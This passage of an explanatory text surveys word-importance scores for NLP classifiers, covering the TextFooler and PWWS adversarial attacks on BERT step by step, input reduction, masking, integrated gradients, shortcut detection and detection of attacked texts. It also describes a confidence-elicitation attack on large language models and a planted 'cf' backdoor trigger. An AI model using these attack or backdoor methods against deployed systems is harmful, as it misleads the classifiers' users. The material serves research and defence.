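where x is the text, y is the predicted label and wᵢ is the word in position i. If a classifier gives "a moving film" a 0.90 probability of being positive and gives "a film" 0.60, "moving" scores 0.30. A negative score means that the classifier becomes more confident without the word. A text of n words takes n + 1 runs, one for the whole text and one for each deletion.

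If deleting a word is treated as replacing its embedding with zeros, the HotFlip formula estimates the same score for every word at once. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used this shortcut in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* and report that it picked the same words for removal as actual deletion did.

The score measures how much the classifier relies on a word, and only within one text. Words with large scores are often ones that people rely on too. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) lists the words in film reviews whose removal most improved a recurrent network's predictions. They include "bravura" in "a bravura exercise in emptiness" and "pleasing" in "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort". Readers would also recognise these words as praise, but the network erred by giving them too much weight relative to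 the rest of the sentence.

### TextFooler

Jin and colleagues built TextFooler around this score. The attack works as follows.

1. Delete each word in turn and compute its score. If a deletion changes the predicted label, add the rise in the new label's probability, which moves the word up the list.
2. Sort the words by score and drop function words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the highest word left, collect up to 50 words whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction). The embeddings come from a set built for finding synonyms.
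4. Discard candidates with a different part of speech, and those that change the sentence too much according to a separate similarity model.
5. Run the classifier on the remaining candidates. If any of them changes the answer, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar, and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that most lowers the correct label's probability, and go on to the next word.

The results were striking in 2019 because BERT had seemed more robust than older networks. On IMDB, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, using an average of 1,134 queries per review. On three other datasets, Jin and colleagues ran a control that changed the same share of words but chose them at random.

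| Dataset | BERT's accuracy before the attack | Words changed | Accuracy under attack, ranked words | Accuracy under attack, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 16.7% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| AG News | 94.2% | 22.0% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 18.5% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

The control shows that which words are edited matters a great deal when the number of edits is limited. It doesn't show that the ranked words are non-robust features, since some of the edits may have changed the correct label. In one example, TextFooler took "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality" and replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". A human reader would also have picked out "contrived" as important, and "engineered" is less disapproving.

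Attackers can rank words the same way when a system returns no probabilities. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes an attack on large language models in which the attacker prompts the model to state its confidence and ranks words by how much deleting them changes the reply.

### When removal and replacement differ

TextFooler uses the effect of deleting a word to predict the effect of replacing it. This can fail when two words carry the same information. Suppose a classifier gives "a charming, delightful film" a 0.97 probability of being positive. Deleting either adjective lowers the probability to 0.95, and deleting both lowers it to 0.30. Each adjective scores only 0.02, although together they account for a drop of 0.67. If deleting "film" lowers the probability to 0.93, "film" scores 0.04 and ranks first. TextFooler might still succeed, because it keeps any replacement that lowers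 the probability and may eventually reach both adjectives. But someone reading the scores would conclude that the classifier hardly uses either adjective.

The assumption can also fail for a single word. In the weighted classifier from the first section, sentiment had a weight of 1.39 and the choice between "film" and "movie" had a weight of 0.41. Suppose "superb" is the only word that carries the sentiment. Deleting it lowers the log-odds of "positive" by 1.39, but replacing it with a true synonym changes nothing. Deleting "film" lowers the log-odds by 0.41, while replacing it with "movie" lowers them by 0.81, because this removes evidence for one label and adds evidence for the other. Deletion therefore ranks the robust feature above the non-robust one.

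Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, took the replacement into account. Their attack, PWWS, computes two numbers for each word. The saliency S is the drop in the correct label's probability when an "unknown word" marker takes the word's place. The second number, ΔP, is the drop caused by the most damaging synonym from WordNet, a large lexical database. For names, the attack also tries the most frequent name of the same type, such as another place, from texts with other labels. It then replaces words in descending order of

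H(wᵢ) = softmax(S)ᵢ · ΔPᵢ,

where the softmax raises e to the power of each saliency and divides by the sum, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1.

Saliency has less influence in this formula than one would expect from the method's name. Two saliencies in the same text can differ by at most 1, since both subtract a probability from the same starting value, so one weight can be at most e, or about 2.7, times another. Suppose word A has a saliency of 0.60 and a best synonym that lowers the probability by 0.05, while word B has a saliency of 0.05 and a best synonym that lowers it by 0.30. A's weight is e^0.55, or about 1.7, times B's, but B's synonym lowers the probability six times as much. PWWS therefore replaces B first, whereas a ranking by saliency would start with A.

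Ren and colleagues also tested saliency on its own and found it little better than attacking words from left to right. Across six combinations of dataset and network, ordering words by saliency reduced accuracy more in three, less in two and equally in one. On ten-way topic classification with a recurrent network, both orders reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 62.5%, while PWWS, which also considers how synonyms would affect the classifier's output, reduced it to 53.0%.

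Deletion fares better in a larger comparison. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) attacked BERT using several ways of ordering the words, while holding the allowed replacements fixed. They also ran a greedy search, which tests every allowed replacement in every position at each step and keeps the best. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded with replacements from two sources: close neighbours in an embedding space, and HowNet, a hand-built database of word meanings.

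| Texts | Replacements | Random order | Deletion score | PWWS | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | Embeddings | 29.9% | 33.7% | 35.3% | 39.5% |
| Yelp reviews | HowNet | 72.3% | 91.9% | 95.1% | 93.2% |
| MR | Embeddings | 17.6% | 17.0% | 21.0% | 20.6% |
| MR | HowNet | 48.8% | 53.6% | 73.6% | 78.6% |
| SNLI | Embeddings | 18.3% | 18.5% | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| SNLI | HowNet | 82.6% | 84.8% | 86.9% | 87.3% |

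With replacements from HowNet, ranking words by deletion score worked much better than random order on the long Yelp reviews. On the single sentences of MR, it worked only slightly better than random order and much worse than PWWS.

The differences are small with embedding neighbours because the attacker has so few choices. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, calculated that under the similarity threshold used there, the average word has 0.72 permitted neighbours, and words with at least one have 2.63 on average. An attack can therefore try nearly every substitution, whatever order it follows. When they removed the constraints and allowed 50 neighbours per word, almost every attack on MR succeeded regardless of order, but the attacks changed 20.2% of the words with random order, 16.4% with deletion order and 10.0% with PWWS.

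These results are compatible with the control by Jin and colleagues, which capped the number of edits. Yoo and colleagues let each attack continue until it succeeded or ran out of words, so a poor ordering mostly led to extra edits. On Yelp reviews on which every method fooled the classifier, using HowNet's replacements, random order changed 7.5% of the words, deletion order 5.1%, PWWS 3.1% and greedy search 2.5%. Deletion scores therefore help predict where a replacement will work, but testing the replacements directly finds much that the scores miss. Attackers accept this loss because deletion needs fewer queries. In the same setting, it took 364 per successful attack, compared with 1,300 for PWWS and 3,668 for greedy search.

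A newer attack, *SEP-Attack* (2026), applies the leave-one-out idea to its own edits. After replacing many words, it restores the original words one at a time, scores each result, and undoes the replacements that matter least. This is a more relevant test for fragile features than deleting the original word, because it measures the effect of the edit an adversary would make.

### Input reduction

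If deletion scores identify the words a prediction depends on, removing only the low-scoring words should leave a meaningful core. Feng and colleagues tested this with a procedure they call input reduction. They removed the least important word, recomputed the scores, and repeated this as long as the model gave the same answer. To find the shortest possible remainder, they also explored several removal orders in parallel, choosing among up to five low-scoring words at each step.

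The experiments covered SNLI and two question-answering tasks, SQuAD (about text passages) and VQA (about pictures). Words were deleted from the hypothesis or question, while the premise, passage or picture was left intact. On average, 1.5 words remained of each SNLI hypothesis, and 2.3 words of each question in both SQuAD and VQA. The models' confidence fell slightly on SNLI and SQuAD, and rose on VQA. In one SQuAD example, a model answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly with a confidence of 0.78, and gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when only the word "did" remained.

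Feng and colleagues then gave crowd workers 200 examples from each task that the model had answered correctly. People's accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 76.4% with the full hypothesis to 27.7% with the reduced one, which is below the one-in-three rate of guessing. Accuracy fell less for contradictions (76.2% to 60.6%) and very little for neutral pairs (55.4% to 52.7%), so the reduced texts were more informative in some classes than in others. On SQuAD, people's score fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and on VQA from 76.1% to 40.6%. When workers compared a reduced text with one of the same length made by removing words at random, they preferred the reduced one between 42% and 62% of the time, depending on the task and label.

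In one example of the procedure going wrong, the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the passage described the practice grounds of two teams. The model gave "Broncos" the lowest score of any word, so the procedure deleted it first. Without it, no reader could tell which team the question meant, yet the model kept giving the right answer with a confidence of about 0.9 until only a few words were left.

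Feng and colleagues consider the low deletion score for "Broncos" correct, because the model did ignore the word. But they point out that deleting one word at a time can miss failures, since a model may respond sensibly to the loss of any one word but not to the loss of several. The scores are also unstable. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the removal of a single word that had seemed unimportant. Feng and colleagues conclude that a heatmap of word scores is misleading because it suggests a weighted sum of separate words, while the network combines words in more complicated ways.

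They attribute the pathology mainly to overconfidence, since ordinary training never teaches a model to be uncertain about fragments. Training the models further to be uncertain about reduced texts supported this explanation. The average reduced SQuAD question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and people's score on these questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6, while the models' accuracy on normal examples hardly changed. Training on randomly shortened texts brought no such improvement.

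Overconfidence probably explains only part of the SNLI result. Feng and colleagues fed 50 reduced examples from each class to a second network with a different architecture, and it gave the same answer as the first in 81.3% of cases. A network that gave every fragment the same label would have agreed in only a third of cases, so the remaining words must carry some signal that both networks learned from the data, perhaps the artifacts that Gururangan and colleagues found in the hypotheses. Input reduction shows that such a signal is enough to produce the model's answer when nearly everything else is gone, but not that it decided the answer for the full sentence.

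### Texts with holes in them

Deleting a word removes information, but it also produces a text unlike those the classifier was trained on, called an out-of-distribution input. Image classifiers tolerate small gaps and blurs fairly well, but *Noiser* (2025) points out that even minor changes to a text can make it out-of-distribution and destabilise the prediction. A drop in probability might therefore reflect the strangeness of the text rather than the loss of the word.

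Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make this objection more carefully in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for one trained model, deleting the word clearly caused the drop. But people expect the score to reflect what the model learned from its data, and the model learned nothing about texts with deleted words, so its response to them depends partly on accidents such as the random starting weights.

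Their example is a BERT classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To score a word, the researcher replaces it with the mask token, a placeholder that BERT saw during pretraining. The score is the model's probability that the word is positive minus its probability that the placeholder is positive. The placeholder never appeared in the sentiment data, so those data did not determine its probability. If one training run gives the placeholder a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.8, a word with a probability of 0.9 in both runs scores 0.4 in the first and 0.1 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

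Hase and colleagues tested which ways of removing tokens disrupt a model least. They removed the same randomly chosen 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens in five ways and compared accuracy, using BERT and the closely related RoBERTa on SNLI and SST-2, with ten training runs each. Accuracy fell least with the mask token and with attention masking, which stops the rest of the network from using the chosen position. BERT was up to 10.5 points less accurate on SST-2 with zero embeddings than with the mask token, and RoBERTa was up to 4.7 points less accurate with plain deletion than with attention masking.

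The fifth way was to let a language model fill each gap with likely words and average the classifier's predictions. It was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it produces the most natural texts, probably because the fillers add evidence of their own. For example, the adjective that fills the gap in "a ___ film" may be favourable or hostile. If so, accuracy after removal doesn't measure only how unfamiliar a text is. The same concern applies to *LIME-LLM* (2026), which argues that masking single words often destroys the structure on which meaning depends, and uses a large language model to write fluent variants instead.

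| Way of removing a word | What the classifier receives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A shorter text | Later words move up, and the grammar may break |
| Mask token | A placeholder in the word's position | The placeholder is usually absent from the task's training data |
| Zero embedding | A list of zeros in the word's position | Large losses of accuracy in the tests by Hase and colleagues |
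| Attention masking | The full text, with one position hidden from the others | Needs access to the inside of the network |
| Retraining without the word | Masked texts, both in training and in testing | Produces a different classifier |

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses attention masking to test importance scores for large language models because masking keeps every word in its place. Masking limits which parts of the input the network can use, unlike the ablation of internal parts, which a later section covers.

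Hase and colleagues' own remedy was to train the classifier on texts with holes as well. For every training text, they added a copy with the same label and 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random. This lowered accuracy on normal texts by an average of 0.7 points and raised accuracy on texts with holes by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the ways of removing words nearly vanished. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, they also ran the same random search on both kinds of model for the tokens whose removal most lowered the model's confidence. The average drop was 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for those trained on texts with holes. A good part of the tokens' apparent importance in the ordinary models therefore probably came from the lack of training on such texts. However, the remedy requires training a new classifier, and the resulting scores explain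 that classifier, not the one already in use.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) adapts ROAR (remove and retrain), which masks the words that a measure ranks highly throughout the dataset, trains a new model, and checks whether its accuracy falls. The masked texts resemble the new model's training data, which was not true of the original model. A fall in accuracy shows that the measure had found real information, but the result is inconclusive if accuracy doesn't fall, because other words may carry the same information. If "charming" is masked, for example, the new model can learn from "delightful". The method therefore recomputes the scores after each round of masking, so that a good measure can find "delightful" next.

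Retraining without a word tests whether the remaining words still predict the label, which is a property of the data. A classifier might rely heavily on "film" even though a new one, trained without it, would do just as well. The deletion score has faults, but it at least concerns the classifier under study.

### Detecting attacked texts by masking words

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) uses the instability of classifiers under masking to detect whether someone has tampered with a text. The detector ranks the words and takes the top 20. Ranking by the size of the gradient at each word worked best. The detector then masks these words one at a time and measures how far the text's embedding (the average of the network's final-layer outputs) moves, using 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings before and after masking. A small recurrent network takes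 the gradient scores and distances in word order and labels the text as normal or attacked.

They tested it on IMDB, AG News and Yelp reviews, attacking RoBERTa and DeBERTa with TextFooler, BERT-Attack (which takes its replacements from a language model) and DeepWordBug (which misspells words). Each of the 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack had 5,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, half of them attacked, and only attacks that had fooled the model counted.

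Masking a word moved the embedding by 0.014 on average in normal texts and by 0.028 in attacked ones, a ratio of about 1.9. When Tuck and Verma masked randomly chosen words instead, the averages were 0.013 and 0.026, and the ratio was almost the same. A successful attack therefore seems to make the representation of the whole text less stable, perhaps because the text now lies close to the boundary between two labels. Tuck and Verma describe the altered words as unusually sensitive, but if those words alone were responsible, a ranking that finds them more reliably than random choice should have produced a clearly higher ratio.

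The gradient ranking still helped with detection. Accuracy averaged 88.5% over the 18 settings, compared with 77.5% for random words, and ranged from 75.5% to 96.8%. It exceeded 85% in 13 settings, and the other five all involved BERT-Attack. The out-of-distribution objection matters less here because a detector needs only a measurable difference between normal and attacked texts, whatever its cause.

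The experiments also show that words changed by an attack rank highly by gradient in the altered text. For RoBERTa on Yelp reviews, when an attack had changed between one and six words, the gradient ranking placed more than 80% of them in the top 20. A random choice of 20 words from a 150-word review would include about 13% of them. Tuck and Verma did not test whether the original words had high deletion scores before the attack. The result also follows partly from the attacks' design, since an attack such as TextFooler chooses influential words and keeps the replacements that most change the output.

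Across datasets, models and ranking methods, detection of BERT-Attack and TextFooler tended to be better when the altered words were identified more accurately (rank correlations of 0.66 and 0.52). This was not true for DeepWordBug, which misspells words (−0.10). Misspellings may be detectable in another way, for instance because they split into unusual tokens.

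## Comparing word attributions across datasets

Deletion scores describe how a classifier responds to one text. To see what it has learned from a whole dataset, researchers can average each word's score over thousands of texts and compare the averages between datasets. The reasoning is that "great" should matter in any review, while a director's name should matter only in film reviews. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, used this reasoning to search for shortcuts automatically.

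The search can start from any attribution method, that is, any way of scoring how much each input word contributed to a prediction. Examples include leave-one-out scoring and integrated gradients, which is widely used.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients to fix a problem with using only the gradient at the input. When a classifier's predicted probability is close to 1, tiny changes to the input barely affect it, so the gradient can be close to zero even for the words that produced the prediction. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no attribution, although the output would be 0 if x were 0.

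Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input. The baseline is an input that stands for the absence of information. For text, it is often a list of zeros in place of every word's embedding. The attribution for coordinate i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the classifier's output for a label, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A word's attribution is the sum over the coordinates of its embedding. In practice, a program averages the gradients at between 20 and 300 points on the line. In the example above, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full rise in the output.

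This agreement follows from completeness, the property that the attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. In the previous section's example, "charming" and "delightful" had deletion scores of only 0.02 each, because either word could stand in for the other. Completeness ensures that the total includes their joint effect, but not that this effect is attributed to the right words.

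A word's attribution also depends on the baseline, which is the input the text is compared with. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with the function F = x₁ · x₂ and the input (1, 1). The function could represent a classifier that reacts only to the phrase "not bad", with x₁ standing for "not" and x₂ for "bad". If the baseline is (0, 0), an empty text, each word gets 0.5. If the baseline is (1, 0), the word "not" alone, "bad" gets 1 and "not" gets 0. Both attributions are correct for their baselines.

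Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the attributions describe the input alone. This is hard with a two-label classifier, because an output near zero for "positive" means near certainty of "negative". If a baseline of zero embeddings gives "positive" a probability of 0.8, the attributions for a text at 0.9 add up to only 0.1, however favourable its words are. The points along the path are also unlike any text in the training data, so the out-of-distribution objection to deletion applies too.

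Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A list of "important words" therefore depends on the method as well as the classifier.

### Separating genuine words from spurious ones

Wang and colleagues call a word genuine if it causally affects the label and spurious if it only correlates with the label. Their procedure has three steps.

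1. Extract the important words. Run a BERT classifier over a dataset and record the attention weight of each word, which sets how much the word contributes to BERT's summary of the text. Multiply the weight by the classifier's confidence, with a minus sign if it predicts "negative". Average over all texts and lower the scores of rare words.
2. Compare datasets. Run the same classifier over a second dataset, rescale both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, and subtract one from the other. Words that score much higher in the first dataset are candidates.
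3. Replace each candidate with related words from synonym embeddings, WordNet and DBpedia, a database of facts from Wikipedia. Keep the candidates whose replacement changes the classifier's accuracy most.

The third step is needed because a genuine word can be specific to one domain. "Delicious" matters in restaurant reviews but hardly occurs in film reviews, so the second step would flag it. Replacing it with a synonym should not change the prediction. By contrast, when Wang and colleagues replaced "bread" with "loaf" in a complaint about a container that let bread go stale, the prediction changed from negative to positive. Replacing "iPhone" with "ipod" in a favourable review of a remote control changed the prediction from positive to negative.

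The main results use attention weights, but Wang and colleagues also tried integrated gradients in the first step. With integrated gradients, human annotators confirmed one more of the top 50 words as shortcuts on SST-2 and two more on Yelp reviews, so the choice of method made little difference here.

Three crowd workers looked at each word in several sample sentences and judged whether it determined the sentiment. Their agreement was fairly good, with an intraclass correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect. The table shows the share of the top 50 words after each step that they judged to be shortcuts.

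| Source of the words | Compared with | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Examples of confirmed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Yelp reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% | recycled, seal, sitcom, longest |
| Yelp reviews | SST-2 | 18% | 30% | 56% | ambiance, bartenders, patio, burgers |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | Amazon electronics reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% | utensils, Cuisinart, Pyrex, Breville |

The steps remove words such as "terrific" that express sentiment. But most words do not determine the sentiment of a sentence, so a random word such as "table" would probably count as a shortcut too. Wang and colleagues give no figure for random words. The check supports the claim that a person would not use the identified shortcuts, while the evidence that the classifier does use them comes from the replacements in step 3.

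Wang and colleagues then masked the confirmed words in both training and testing and measured whether classifiers became more accurate on unfamiliar data. Accuracy on SST-2 rose from 71.5% to 72.8% for a classifier trained on kitchen reviews, and from 73.1% to 74.1% for one trained on electronics reviews. A classifier trained on SST-2 improved from 87.4% to 87.8% on kitchen reviews but fell from 84.3% to 83.7% on electronics reviews. The changes are small, and the paper doesn't report how much accuracy varied between training runs.

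The retrained classifier correctly classified 24% of the kitchen reviews that contained a shortcut and that the original classifier had got wrong. However, its accuracy on all reviews containing a shortcut stayed at 99.15%, so it must have made about as many new mistakes as it corrected. None of these tests involved an adversary, so they provide little evidence about accuracy under attack.

### When both datasets share the shortcut

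The comparison in step 2 can only find a shortcut that is absent or weaker in the second dataset. Datasets built in the same way may well share shortcuts. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words correlate with contradiction in crowdsourced inference data but not in text written under more natural conditions. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for both SNLI and MNLI, so comparing the two could easily misclassify "nobody" as genuine. Finding that shortcut would take a third dataset with a different origin.

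The same concern applies to Amazon's kitchen and electronics reviews, which cover different topics but come from customers of the same shop. A classifier trained on kitchen reviews scored 98.2% on electronics reviews but only 71.5% on SST-2. Much of what it learned therefore works across Amazon reviews but not elsewhere, and comparing two Amazon categories would tend to hide this limit.

Using one classifier for both datasets creates another difficulty. If the classifier has learned to treat "Spielberg" as a sign of praise, it will probably do so wherever the name appears. The name gets a low score on restaurant reviews mainly because it rarely appears there, and the penalty for rare words lowers the score further. Step 2 may therefore find words specific to a domain rather than words that mislead the classifier, which would explain why kitchen brands dominate one of the lists.

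Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, tested whether differences in word attributions between datasets predict a fall in performance, and got a negative result. They averaged each word's integrated gradients separately over a source dataset and a target dataset, and defined drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two lists of averages. If shortcuts specific to one domain cause classifiers to fail elsewhere, performance should fall more when drift is greater. Across 12 pairs of datasets drawn from film, product and hotel reviews and tweets, the correlation between drift and the fall in performance was 0.007 when one classifier processed both datasets, 0.04 when they counted only words found in both datasets, and 0.21 when each dataset had its own classifier.

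Harkare and colleagues explain that the shared words are mostly general sentiment words such as "great", whose attributions are stable, while the words that cause problems occur in only one of the datasets. Twelve pairs are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result does not support the idea that differences in attribution reveal which shortcuts are harmful.

Step 3 partly addresses these problems, but it assumes that a classifier's prediction stays the same when a true synonym replaces a genuine word. TextFooler succeeds because the prediction often changes. Step 3 can therefore mistake a genuine word for a shortcut. It can also miss a real shortcut. If the training data favour several famous directors, for example, replacing one with another leaves the prediction unchanged.

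### What makes a word spurious

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a stricter standard that needs neither annotators nor a second dataset. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should predict the label by itself. With two labels, this means that

p(y | word i is present) = 0.5 for every word i.

By this standard, even "amazing" is spurious in film reviews. A competent reader knows that the word can be sarcastic or follow a negation, and judges the review by how its words combine. Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation is useful to anyone who only wants accurate labels, but they are concerned with datasets meant to test understanding.

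They model the bias of the people who create a dataset as a habit of discarding examples. Suppose that the authors start from texts that meet the standard but discard a share r of the negative texts containing "amazing". The probability that a text with the word is positive then rises from 0.5 to 1/(2 − r), or about 0.56 if r is 0.2. Collecting more data in the same way does not reduce the bias, but it does make the bias easier to detect. To find biased words, Gardner and colleagues compute

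z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p̂ is the share of the word's occurrences that have a given label, p₀ is the share expected without bias (one third for SNLI), and n is the number of occurrences.

The test uses a 1% significance level, corrected for 28,000 words, which puts the threshold for z at about 5. To pass, a word that occurs 100 times has to appear with one label 57% of the time, but a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36%. The test therefore picks up slight biases in common words that a ranking by PMI would miss. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the strongest evidence for "neutral", and "there" had the strongest for "entailment".

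To test whether classifiers learn these biases, Gardner and colleagues gave ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, sentence pairs containing only a single word. Words with high z raised the probability of their label more than words with low z did, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. This shows that ALBERT associates the words with the labels, but not how much "for" matters in a full sentence, since a one-word text is far from anything in the training data.

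One of the examples from Gardner and colleagues suggests that the standard is too strict. They also tested a task in which a program decides whether a phrase belongs to the verb, as in "ate spaghetti with forks", or to the noun, as in "ate spaghetti with meatballs". The pair "have" and "of" almost always predicts the noun. They say that this is not an artifact, because English grammar nearly forces the answer, but they needed knowledge of English to make that exception.

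*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) makes this point in general, using a toy grammar and a causal model. It shows that a word can correlate with the label even when changing the word would never change the label, and that a word can be uncorrelated with the label even when changing it would. For the second case, suppose that every review reads "good", "bad", "not good" or "not bad", and that all four are equally common. "Not" appears in as many positive reviews as negative ones, so it meets the standard of Gardner and colleagues, yet deleting it always reverses the label.

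If only a fifth of the reviews contain "not", "good" goes with a positive label 80% of the time and fails the standard, although its meaning has not changed. The word would pass only if reviewers negated it exactly half the time. Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word will correlate with the label, and that only domain knowledge can identify which correlations threaten robustness.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates two kinds of spurious feature by whether they are necessary or sufficient for a label. A feature is necessary for a given label to the extent that changing only that feature would change the label. It is sufficient to the extent that adding it to a text with a different label would produce the given label. Reviewers can praise or criticise any film, so a title such as "Titanic" is neither, and a classifier should ignore it. "Not" is often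 necessary but rarely sufficient. Removing it from "not good" reverses the verdict, but adding "the film is not long" to a favourable review leaves the review favourable. A classifier that ignored "not" would be worse, so it should learn to use the word in context.

### Attributions as a guide to suspect words

If any influential word is suspect, attributions alone are enough to choose which words to penalize during training. Harkare and colleagues calculate each word's attribution by multiplying a single gradient by the network's internal representation of the word. They flag the quarter of the words in each text with the largest attributions, then add a loss term that penalizes large attributions on those words.

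They trained RoBERTa on three of their four datasets and tested it on the fourth, with eight runs for each setting. When the fourth dataset was tweets, the F1 score was lower than on the familiar data by an average of 0.244 with the penalty, 0.260 without it, and 0.261 when the procedure flagged random words. The standard deviations were between 0.015 and 0.028, so the advantage is plausible but uncertain. A rival method that uses no attributions had a slightly smaller drop of 0.238. On film, product and hotel reviews, choosing words by attribution brought no clear benefit over choosing them at random.

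A good sentiment classifier relies heavily on words like "great" and "terrible", so the rule must often flag them along with user names and hashtags. The penalty may help by spreading the classifier's reliance over more words, in which case the improvement would not show that the flagged words were shortcuts.

Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, used attributions to decide which words to edit. Metamorphic testing, a software engineering method, checks whether a program's output stays the same after a change that should not matter. They picked the most influential word in a text and had a language model remove it or replace it with a weaker one. In a second kind of test, the language model inserted a distracting word. Two automatic filters then discarded edits that changed the meaning or read badly. They ran the tests on four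 classifiers with SST-2, AG News and a set of software issues from GitHub.

Their guided tests found 2.30 times as many verified failures as simpler edits did. Most of this advantage came from the language model's rewriting. When the language model weakened or removed the word with the highest attribution, 4.63% of the edits changed the prediction and passed the filters, compared with 3.91% for a random word. For insertions, the figures were 2.76% and 2.67%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Occlusion, which blanks out one word at a time and is close to the leave-one-out score, was the best guide, ahead of integrated gradients.

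The failures can be traced to specific words. Removing "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed the predicted topic. The name is a clear shortcut, since the agency covers every topic. In the GitHub data, removing the word "bug" from a report that still described an error often changed the label from "bug" to something else. Whether this word is a shortcut is debatable, because a person sorting the reports would also pay attention to it.

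People judged that 94.7% of the edits that passed the meaning filter kept the label. But one of the published examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and a classifier that changes its answer to "negative" is arguably correct.

### Words with a known effect

Readers will probably find an attribution that highlights "terrific" convincing, even if it is wrong because the classifier relied on "Spielberg". An attribution that highlights "AFP" may look like a mistake even when it is accurate. Sundararajan and colleagues found that they could not tell from ordinary tests whether an odd result came from the altered data, the classifier or the attribution method. When researchers have planted a word and confirmed that it controls the prediction, they know what a good attribution should highlight and can count a miss against the method.

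One test by Wang and colleagues used a classifier that distinguished surgeons from other physicians in short biographies. Earlier researchers had kept only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians in the data, so that words such as "she" and "his" would predict the occupation. Six of the ten top-ranked words were gendered, and the top 50 included nine of the 12 gendered words in the data.

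A planted correlation does not guarantee that a classifier relies on it. When Wang and colleagues masked the gendered words in both training and testing, overall accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%, so other words carried nearly the same information. Masking the words only in training reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.5 to 0.9 percentage points, mainly because accuracy for women fell from 99.5% to 92.4%.

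*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) planted a much stronger signal. Wang and Jia inserted the meaningless word "cf" into 10% of the training texts to create a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a classifier give a chosen label whenever the word appears. Adding "cf" three times to a test text produced the wrong label in at least 92% of cases. In a second experiment, they used TextFooler and recorded which words it replaced.

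The classifier in these experiments labels 1,000 copies of a text, each with a random 80% of the words masked, and takes a majority vote. EnsembleSHAP scores a word by how often the copies where it is unmasked get the winning label. Wang and Jia compared it with Shapley values and LIME. Shapley values average a word's effect over many orders of adding words to the text, while LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the classifier's answers on partly masked texts. The table gives the share of planted or replaced words that each method placed in its top ten.

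| Dataset | Words to find | EnsembleSHAP | Shapley values | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Planted "cf" | 100% | 98.7% | 49.8% |
| IMDB | Planted "cf" | 93.2% | 60.8% | 8.8% |
| AG News | Planted "cf" | 98.3% | 93.6% | 27.6% |
| SST-2 | Replaced by TextFooler | 84.2% | 86.4% | 57.3% |
| IMDB | Replaced by TextFooler | 29.4% | 24.3% | 6.1% |
| AG News | Replaced by TextFooler | 52.9% | 52.3% | 26.2% |

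SST-2 texts have about 21 words, so ten randomly chosen words would include around 42% of the planted ones. LIME did little better. Wang and Jia also ran the two rival methods on the underlying classifier rather than on the vote, which puts those methods at a disadvantage.

Every method found a smaller share of the words TextFooler changed on IMDB and AG News than of the planted words. This is partly because the attack changed about 14 words per IMDB review, and a list of ten cannot hold them all. It is also less certain which words the methods should have found. TextFooler keeps a replacement even if it lowers the correct label's probability only slightly, so some of the replaced words may have mattered little, and some of the words it left alone may have contributed to the error.

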